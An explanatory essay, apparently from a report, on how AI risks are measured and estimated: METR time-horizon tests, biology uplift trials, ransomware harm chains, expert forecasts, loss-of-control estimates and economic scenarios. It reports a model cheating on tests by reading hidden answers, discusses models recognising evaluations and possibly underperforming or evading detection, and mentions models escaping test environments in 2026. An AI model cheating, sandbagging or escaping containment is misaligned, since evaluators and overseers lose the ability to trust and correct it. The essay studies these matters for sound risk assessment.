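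How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the assessor wants to know. A program that passes its tests only because the model read the answers is useless to an employer. For the developer of the hacking model, though, the model's success in reaching hidden files is a little evidence of hacking skill. It would still be wrong to count the run as a success on a twenty-hour programming task, because it doesn't show that the model could do the task without cheating. It seems better to report the cheating separately, as evidence about the model's hacking ability and behavior.

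METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and that it fell short of the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but relying on the trend means assuming that the model is roughly on it, which is one of the things a test is supposed to check. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

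### The ceiling of a test

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. METR's suite had about 230 tasks at the time of the March analysis, none longer than 30 hours. On its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore mostly extrapolation.

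Earlier models were already hard to measure. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". Near the ceiling, the method can also produce strange results. METR recalculated the Opus 4.6 estimate as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve the model's record, but its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Leaving out publicly available tasks brought the estimate down to about 7 hours. METR still thinks that the choice of tasks causes more error than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

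How long a task takes a person is also uncertain. Where nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimated its length. About four fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value, so a task listed at 20 hours could easily take 5.

METR has since extended its tests. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the 16-hour warning shouldn't be applied to the new results. Some of the new tasks require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs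 useful. Being able to measure longer tasks is clearly an improvement, but timing real people on very long tasks is expensive, so the task lengths will probably rely even more on estimates.

### What testers fail to draw out

An evaluation measures a model together with the tools, instructions and computing budget that the testers gave it. METR first tries different setups on a small set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main tests and checks whether the model had enough budget to finish. Testers who do this badly will underestimate what the model can do, a problem called under-elicitation. Even careful testers have limited time. An evaluation at METR typically takes at least one or two weeks, while a criminal group with access to the hacking model would have all year to find a better setup.

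Criminals can also try again, so the developer should report results for repeated attempts at the same target. The average success rate could mislead in either direction about what persistence would achieve. Attempts at the same task aren't independent. When METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it would complete about 62% of all the tasks within three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would complete 87.5%.

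Outsiders can also add tools after release. Somebody might connect the hacking model to a program that scans thousands of hospital networks and returns every error message to the model. The model would be the one the developer tested, but the combination could do much more. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose capabilities depend on context, prompting and connected tools. Assessors should at least list the tools they assumed, so that people know when the result is out of date.

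A model that recognises a test may behave differently there than in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, which would make it look safer than it is, or deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, which would make it look less capable. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. This doesn't prove that the model held anything back, and its cheating was fairly open. METR found the openness somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Such models could be either safer or more deceptive, and METR says that an ordinary test before release can't show which, because finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

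### From test tasks to real work

Under-elicitation makes test results too low, but results can also overstate how well a model would do real work, because test tasks are tidier. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while real work usually depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. METR has also found that models score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

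OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports internal estimates of how often the company's agents succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By contrast, even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol implies that it succeeds more than half the time on METR's four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes this kind of gap as evidence that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work.

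He is probably right about using the horizon as a direct measure of real work, but the two sets of figures use different scales. METR times its tasks with people new to the material, who might need much longer for a task that takes an OpenAI researcher four hours. OpenAI also estimated its own agents' success rates. The type of work matters at least as much as its length, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. The developer of the hacking model should expect similar differences in success rates between tasks such as finding a flaw and moving through a hospital's network unnoticed.

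### Novices in a biology laboratory

A more direct way to measure a model's effect is to give it to some people and compare them with people who don't have it. The gain in success at a task over what people achieve with the tools they already had is called uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model how someone might produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

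The trial's main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and outside forecasters had also expected far more successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

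After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed at such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with AI, with an interval from 7 to 26. An analysis designed after the fact deserves less trust than one registered in advance, although other versions of the model produced similar estimates. The group with AI also got further in the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

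The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed. It doesn't show that they had no effect, and it didn't cover experts or late-2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case or applying it to models with extra tools. An average may also be the wrong measure for estimating the risk of a rare disaster, which could depend on what the few most capable people can do. The researchers found no subgroup that benefited more than others, but only one task, growing cells, had enough successes for them to check this.

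It is also unclear why models that scored well on tests gave so little practical help. The written tests may miss the manual side of laboratory work, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If so, the effect might stay modest until models become better at teaching physical skills. Another possibility is that participants hadn't learned to use the models well, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. In that case, the effect could grow as people get more practice, even with the same models. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, which counts slightly against this second explanation, though they may not have used the models more skilfully.

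The developer of the hacking model could run a similar trial, with novices attacking practice networks, but would face the same timing problem. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, companies had released several newer models.

### More code, but not much more software

Beneficial effects are also smaller in real use than in tests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active person from exactly one year earlier. Comparing people within the same year could have skewed the results, because many who seem not to use AI use it privately.

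AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for others to use) by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

The 180% rise in commits includes the effect of agents that work alone, but the 30% rise in releases doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 140%, still far above 30%.

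Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks, because people still have to review, test and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the later stages. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

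Suppose both inputs start at 1. If code rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

This is good evidence that an assessor shouldn't count coding activity as finished software, but weaker evidence about the exact size of the gap between them. People chose when to adopt the tools rather than being assigned them at random, though the researchers checked for bias in several ways. The figures for releases cover only people who had released something shortly before adopting AI. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and measure quality only indirectly.

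The number of flaws the hacking model finds is rather like the number of commits. Volunteers who maintain free software still have to check each report, write a repair and persuade hospitals to install it. Criminals have bottlenecks too, such as choosing victims and negotiating ransoms. If the defenders' bottleneck is tighter, limited release could be worth much less than the $5 billion of repairs in the payoff table, while the losses from attacks would shrink by less. The data on programmers don't show that hospitals or criminals work under the same constraints, so the drop from 180% to 30% is not a reason to divide both the repair benefits and the attack losses by six.

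### Entering weak evidence

Suppose the hacking model breaks into 12 of 20 practice networks without cheating. The developer can enter this in the assessment as a lower bound on the model's ability under those conditions, since better tools could only raise the number. The eight failures are much weaker evidence of the model's limits, because other testers might have succeeded. The result doesn't set a minimum for harm, because the practice networks may have had no security staff watching them, and the filters may stop real criminals.

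A range makes more sense when errors could go in either direction and someone can explain its width. The biology trial's 0.74 to 2.62 is such a range, but it covers only uncertainty about the people and tasks studied. For a newer model, the developer would have to widen it by judgement and say by how much. METR did something similar when it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the pace on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence about the company as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence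 METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the width of METR's range.

A wide range can still be precise enough for a judgement about risk. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at between 75 and 350 minutes and considered the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but METR would presumably have reached the same judgement at either end.

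If the result depends on one contested choice, such as how to score cheating, the assessor should enter several cases rather than average them. Averaging the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 117 hours, which no scoring method produces. Suppose the same dispute arises over the hacking model, with strict scoring implying 1 unit of harm a month and generous scoring implying 6. If an equivalent open model is expected after four months, the marginal harm is 4 units under strict scoring and 24 under generous scoring. The developer had set 24 units as the point at which general release would count as a failure, so whether it passes depends entirely on the scoring rule. Readers can see this only if the assessment shows both cases.

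Sometimes the evidence supports only a statement that a threshold cannot be ruled out, a form of words that OpenAI has used about hacking ability. Suppose the developer's threshold is a 10% chance of breaking into a well-defended hospital network, and the model fails at all 20 attempts on realistic copies. If the true chance is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures is:

(1 − p)^20

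A model right at the threshold of p = 10% would produce the same clean record about 12% of the time. The developer would need to see the model fail 29 times in a row to bring that below 5%, and even then the result would apply only to the tools and budget it had tested. With a 10% chance per network, a gang that attacked ten similar networks would have a 65% chance of getting into at least one.

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a capability threshold, it is not giving a probability, and a reader who takes the phrase to mean "probably not" or "probably" is adding information the test didn't provide. The phrase can also become a habit, because a developer that tests badly enough will never be able to rule anything out. The developer should therefore state before testing which result would rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and how many attempts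 that would take.

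## Estimating harm from a single release

Even a reliable test result is only one of the quantities that determine how much harm a release causes. A risk model links it to the others in a chain that runs from the model's capability to the damage. The simplest chain for the hacking model multiplies four numbers:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

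If the model is generally released, the developer expects 50 gangs to use it to extort hospital groups, each making 4 serious attempts a year. It thinks 1% of the attempts will succeed and that each success will cost $100 million. That gives 200 attempts, 2 successes and $200 million of harm a year. The losses in the payoff table were larger because they covered every kind of attack.

The same chain works for the other options. If vetting keeps out all but 5 of the gangs, limited release causes $20 million of harm. These are gross figures. To get the marginal harm, the developer would have to run the chain again for the counterfactual and subtract the result.

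### How four errors combine

Nobody knows any of these inputs well. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that each one lies within a factor of 3 of its central value, which means between 17 and 150 gangs and a success rate between 0.33% and 3% per attempt. The usual distribution for such errors is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. Each central value is then as likely to be more than three times too high as more than three times too low.

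The effect on the product depends on whether the errors are related. Independent errors partly cancel, so the overall factor grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. If all four inputs are always wrong in the same direction and by the same proportion, the factors multiply in full:

independent: 3^√4 = 9

moving together: 3⁴ = 81

The median stays at $200 million, but the mean rises as the range widens. If S is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the product, then:

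mean = median × exp(S²/2)

Each input has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or about 0.67, on the logarithmic scale. If the inputs are independent, S is 1.34 and the mean is about 2.4 times the median. If they are perfectly correlated, S is 2.67 and the mean is about 35 times the median.

| Harm per year | Inputs independent | Inputs move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $200 million | $200 million |
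| 90% range | $22 million to $1.8 billion | $2.5 million to $16 billion |
| Mean | $490 million | $7.1 billion |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 11% | 27% |
| Chance of more than $10 billion | 0.2% | 7% |

A developer that published only the $200 million central case would leave out nearly 60% of the expected harm in the first column and 97% in the second. Most of the missing harm comes from unlikely outcomes. The worst 5% of outcomes account for 38% of the expected harm if the inputs are independent and 85% if they move together.

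The truth probably lies between the two columns. A gang that breaks the filters and sells access would increase both the number of attackers and their chance of success, but not necessarily the damage from each attack. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of each pair of inputs widens the factor from 9 to 21 and raises the mean to about $1.1 billion.

The mean of $7.1 billion deserves some suspicion, though, because half of it comes from outcomes above $250 billion, which have a less than 0.4% chance of happening. To cause $250 billion of damage, about 300 gangs would have to make 24 attempts each, succeed 6% of the time and cause $600 million of damage per success, hitting more than 400 hospital groups in one year. The developer has no evidence about this part of the curve, which comes entirely from the choice of a lognormal distribution. The developer would do better to publish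 the chances of exceeding particular losses as well as the mean, so that readers can see how much the mean depends on the extreme tail.

### From test scores to dollars

One of the first systematic attempts to fill in such chains with real figures comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyber attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same four inputs as the example above. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the baseline without useful AI is:

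10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Several of these inputs were themselves calculated from other estimates. To count the gangs, the researchers assumed that 700 affiliates (criminals who rent ransomware from a supplier) were active worldwide. They then estimated what share worked in groups of about ten, attacked firms of the right size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through unpatched software. This left about 10 gangs, but other plausible shares gave 1 or 40. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at nine steps that an attacker has to complete, such as getting into the network (60%) and moving through it (65%).

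The inputs to the formula are also not fully independent. Criminals don't publish their failures, so there is little data on failed attacks. Two of the three estimates of the number of attempts therefore started from the number of successes and assumed a success rate of about 10%. If the true rate were lower, those estimates would be higher and the product would hardly change, so errors in related inputs can cancel as well as compound. The researchers chose 200 attempts, giving more weight to the third estimate, which was based on how much work a gang of ten can do.

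They also scaled the model up to all affiliates, which implied ransom payments of about $600 million a year, and compared this with the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis had counted for 2024. The comparison is reassuring about the overall scale, but it doesn't test the individual inputs.

Estimating how AI changes these inputs is harder. The researchers used two sets of hacking tests. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each set. An expert looked at one of these tasks and assumed that the gangs had an AI model that could do it and everything easier. The expert estimated, for example, the gangs' new chance of getting into a firm's network, along with the lowest and highest plausible values. The experts then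 discussed their answers and estimated again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had tried the idea in a pilot study with Cybench.

This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each person in each round, and only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware model, to compare them with the humans. In each case, they combined the inputs by simulation, using one expert's distributions at a time.

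According to the simulated experts, ransomware gangs with the best AI of October 2025 would most likely cause $103 million of harm a year, with a 90% range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The baseline of $102 million was calculated differently, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each input, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and these methods can give very different results from the same inputs.

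The range extends from about one-fourteenth of its middle value to about 14 times that value. Combining the ranges of the four inputs as if they were independent gives about the same width, so the simulation apparently includes little of the joint movement among inputs that produced the factor of 81.

The human experts expected AI to increase harm much more, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. Their distribution was also so skewed that its mean, the expected harm, lay above the 75th percentile. A range covering only the middle half of their estimates would therefore have excluded it.

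In two of the nine models, large-company ransomware and state espionage, AI appeared to reduce the harm, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the central value stays the same. In the hospital example, if the four inputs are independent and each is uncertain by a factor of 2 instead of 3, the mean falls from $490 million to about $285 million. An assessor who is overconfident about the effects of AI could therefore conclude that it reduces harm.

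The link between tests and inputs seems to be the weakest part of the method. Neither set of tests measures skill at negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench, partly because its cryptography tasks are relevant to how well an attacker can encrypt files. One human expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers.

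The models also assume that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The developer of the hacking model would need this factor, because its three options differ mainly in who gets access. In the hospital example, the number of gangs implicitly includes this factor. For now, the researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The best AI of October 2025 was also well behind the models that companies were deciding whether to release in 2026.

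### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the final risk directly and see how their estimates change under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises one such study from 2025, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

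| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed model weights, protection against prompts that bypass a model's filters, and a legal duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, so the study doesn't show that safeguards would reduce the 1.5%. Oddly, the median was higher for a good test result than for widespread ability to make a live virus, even though the latter is much closer to the harm. Perhaps the experts took the test result as a sign of broader ability, but differences this small may be noise.

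If the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, expected deaths rise by at least 1,200 a year, because each epidemic in the forecast kills at least 100,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a much larger increase from a smaller rise in probability. In its model, AI helps an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make viruses as complex as influenza, and the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report estimates the resulting harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. This implies that an average epidemic kills roughly 2 million people and that each death is valued at $12 million. The gap between 1,200 and 10,000 therefore comes from the assumed number of deaths per epidemic.

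Most participants thought that AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025. That met one of the study's conditions, so anyone who took its conditional forecast literally should then have raised the risk for 2028 from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later group of forecasters didn't do this. The institute surveyed 77 people before the results of the novice biology trial came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster still put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were not necessarily the same people as before, and some may not have known about the o3 result. Still,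 this is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts, because people's estimates may not change as expected once the condition comes true.

The same group overestimated how much AI would help in practice. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters expected 16%. Forecasters in the two surveys therefore underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how many novices would succeed. An assessor who corrected only the first error would have made the final estimate worse.

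After seeing the trial results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change makes sense because what average novices can do in eight weeks is only one part of the risk. Based on their answers, the median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore roughly double their original estimate. This link is useful for a risk model, although it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

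### Invented catastrophes with insurance estimates

Analysts using either approach must name a harm before they can estimate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that naming the harm is the main difficulty with frontier AI. Drug regulators already know what liver damage looks like, so they mostly need to find out how often a new drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the events that might need a probability. Analysts also tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

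Carpenter and colleagues propose dividing the work between two groups. The first writes detailed stories of catastrophes that haven't happened, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates the probability and losses of each. As the groups repeat this process, some harms that nobody had imagined become harms that people have imagined but not seen. Decision-makers then combine the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues think the groups should be independent of each other, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it too believable.

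The proposal is modelled on terrorism insurance in the United States. In a 2024 exercise, the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specified the wind speed and which parts of the city the bomb would contaminate. With this much detail, an insurer can look up its policies in the area and add up its losses. But in the quoted instructions, the government asked only about losses, not about how likely the attack was. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating the harm from a specified event, which is the easier half of the proposal.

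To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process. Events happen independently at a steady average rate, each causes a random loss, and the total is:

total loss = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from the last event

The expected loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. In the hospital example, this is 2 successful attacks a year multiplied by $100 million. But even if both averages are exactly right, there is a 14% chance of a year with no successful attacks and a 5% chance of a year with five or more. A first year with no successful attacks would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had overestimated the risk.

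A hypothetical catastrophe is counted in the same way. Suppose the scenario writers describe a self-spreading attack that reaches hospitals across the country, and the underwriters estimate a 0.15% chance a year and a loss of $60 billion. Multiplying the two adds $90 million a year to the $200 million expected from ordinary extortion. A developer that used only past attacks would omit this harm.

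Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could also reduce exaggerated fears, because it replaces a vague worry with a specific story that people can examine. This is plausible, but detail can have the opposite effect. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler event that the story includes, although it can't be. An underwriter who reads about a gang, a stolen password and a particular hospital may therefore overestimate the probability of that scenario. Asking for the probability of the general event first might help. The paper supports its proposal with a mathematical model rather than a trial with underwriters, so it isn't clear how large this problem would be.

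### Why loss of control is harder to estimate

Loss of control means an AI model acts in ways that the people responsible for it can't stop or correct. The four-part chain works badly for this risk because every input becomes hard to define. For example, an assessor can at least try to count criminal gangs, but if the model itself is the source of the harm, it isn't clear whether to count one actor or one for each running copy.

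The estimate depends heavily on whether copies of a model fail independently or together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies and each has a 0.1% chance of escaping control. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. If they share a flaw that makes either all of them escape or none, the chance is only 0.1%, but an escape would involve all 1,000 copies. Copies of one model have the same weights, so their behaviour is probably correlated, but nobody knows how strongly.

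The chance of success is no easier to estimate for loss of control. A criminal's aims are usually clear, and the developer can test how well the model helps to achieve them. For loss of control, the developer would also need to know what the model would try to do in situations that testers haven't created. The damage also has no obvious upper limit, so expected harm could depend almost entirely on unlikely, extreme outcomes.

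Murray and colleagues point out that their method compares a type of attack with and without AI, so it runs into difficulty when the attack doesn't happen today. The numbers of attackers and attempts are then both zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. With no useful baseline, forecasters have to invent the absolute numbers. Loss of control is the clearest example, because it can't happen without AI. The researchers say that threats nobody has thought of would need a different method.

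Models escaped test environments in the summer of 2026, so small containment failures do happen, and companies can measure how quickly they detect and stop them. A scenario writer could describe a model that copies itself to rented servers, and an underwriter could estimate the cost of finding and deleting the copies. But people regained control after the 2026 escapes, so those incidents are weak evidence of how often an escape would become permanent. An assessor could still include loss of control as an adverse case without giving it a probability, which seems more honest than combining four guesses into a figure.

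### The false-precision objection

Critics could say much the same about the other estimates. The SaferAI paper gives the most likely harm from ransomware as $103,297,672.4354, exact to a hundredth of a cent, although the top of the 90% range is about 200 times the bottom. The extra digits are just unrounded computer output, but rounding the figure to $100 million wouldn't strengthen the evidence. In the later biology survey, the middle half of the first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, also a 200-fold difference. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes existing studies in that field as being at an early stage and often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. Once a number appears in a developer's risk report, however, people may quote it without the range or the warnings.

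Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Suppose the chief scientist estimates that attacks on hospitals will cause $200 million of harm a year and the regulator estimates $4 billion. The totals alone don't show why the estimates differ. If they compare their chains, they might find that they agree on 50 gangs and $100 million per success, but that the regulator expects 10 attempts per gang instead of 4 and a success rate of 8% instead of 1%. They could then look for evidence on those two inputs. If both had just called the risk "moderate", they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

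A chain can also help the developer decide what to study first, but only if some inputs are more uncertain than others. If all four are independent and uncertain by a factor of 3, learning any one of them exactly reduces the overall factor only from 9 to 6.7. If the damage per success is instead uncertain by a factor of 10, the overall factor is 20. Learning the damage exactly would reduce it to 6.7, while learning any other input would reduce it only to 16. In that case, the developer should ask hospitals about their losses before paying for more hacking tests.

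SaferAI's results give this argument only limited support. In the ransomware model, the chance of success has the widest range, from 0.4% to 15%, which suggests that more evidence about it would help most. But across the nine models, no single input explained most of the uncertainty or most of the increase in harm, so a developer would often need to address several inputs.

A chain can also leave out a route to harm, just as a reverse stress test can. Better figures for the listed inputs would then narrow the estimated range without making it more accurate, so the developer still needs outsiders to suggest other routes.

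It seems better to publish the chain than to withhold it, provided that the inputs and their ranges appear with the total. In the hospital example, annual harm probably lies between $20 million and $2 billion if errors in the inputs are independent, and could be much higher if they are not. This range is less satisfying than a single figure of $200 million, but a reader who thinks the 1% success rate is wrong can replace it and recalculate the total.

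## Economic and social scenarios for AI

Economists estimate what AI as a whole will add to an economy by multiplying a few uncertain quantities, much as a risk model estimates the harm from one release, and their results vary just as widely. Recent scenarios for 2030 range from less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year to a pace that would double incomes every five years. Governments have also written scenarios, some with almost no numbers. A developer that wants to count the economic benefits of a release will probably start from one of these sets of scenarios, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

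### Tasks and savings

The basic calculation is short:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average cost saving on that share

If AI makes a tenth of the economy's work 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this calculation holds for small changes in any efficient economy.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, used the formula in 2024 to argue that the gains from AI would be small. He took about 20% of work, weighted by its share of GDP, to be exposed to AI. He then assumed that automating the work would pay within ten years for only 23% of that, which leaves 4.6%. Trials suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs, and since labour makes up little more than half of all costs, the total saving was about 14%:

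0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore be about 0.7% higher after ten years. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites this as about 0.07 percentage points a year, against roughly 1 point in optimistic studies. The estimate is now largely outdated, because the trials behind it used AI tools from 2023 or earlier. But anyone who expects a larger gain still has to explain which of its inputs should be larger.

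Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, do this for the United States. Their paper comes from an institute belonging to the AI developer Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the subject. It separates the work AI could affect from the work people actually do with it:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × saving per task

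In the formula, 0.6 is labour's share of income. The saving is expressed as a logarithm, which suits large changes better than a percentage. A saving of 0.45 means the cost of a task falls by 36%. In the "substantial" scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
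| Saving per task (fall in cost) | 0.30 (26%) | 0.45 (36%) | 0.80 (55%) |
| Productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows 2% a year and unemployment is 3.8%. Each of the three inputs in the extreme scenario is no more than three times its value in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as large. Raising any one input alone from its modest value to its extreme value would lift the productivity gain from 0.7% to only about 2%. Readers can try their own values in Anthropic's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*.

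The inputs for 2026 are much better supported by evidence than those for 2030. All three scenarios start in mid-2026, with AI able to affect 14% of tasks and people using it for a tenth of that work. The 14% comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The tenth is a judgement, set below the 18% of firms that used AI in late 2025 because those firms used it for only some of their work. The values for 2030 are assumptions. The savings start from field trials and are about a quarter of what conversations with Claude would suggest. This seems prudent, because when programmers produced more code, releases increased by much less.

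### From productivity to pay and jobs

GDP rises by more than productivity in these scenarios because firms also buy more equipment, such as computers to run AI. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5% to GDP, on top of the 3% from productivity.

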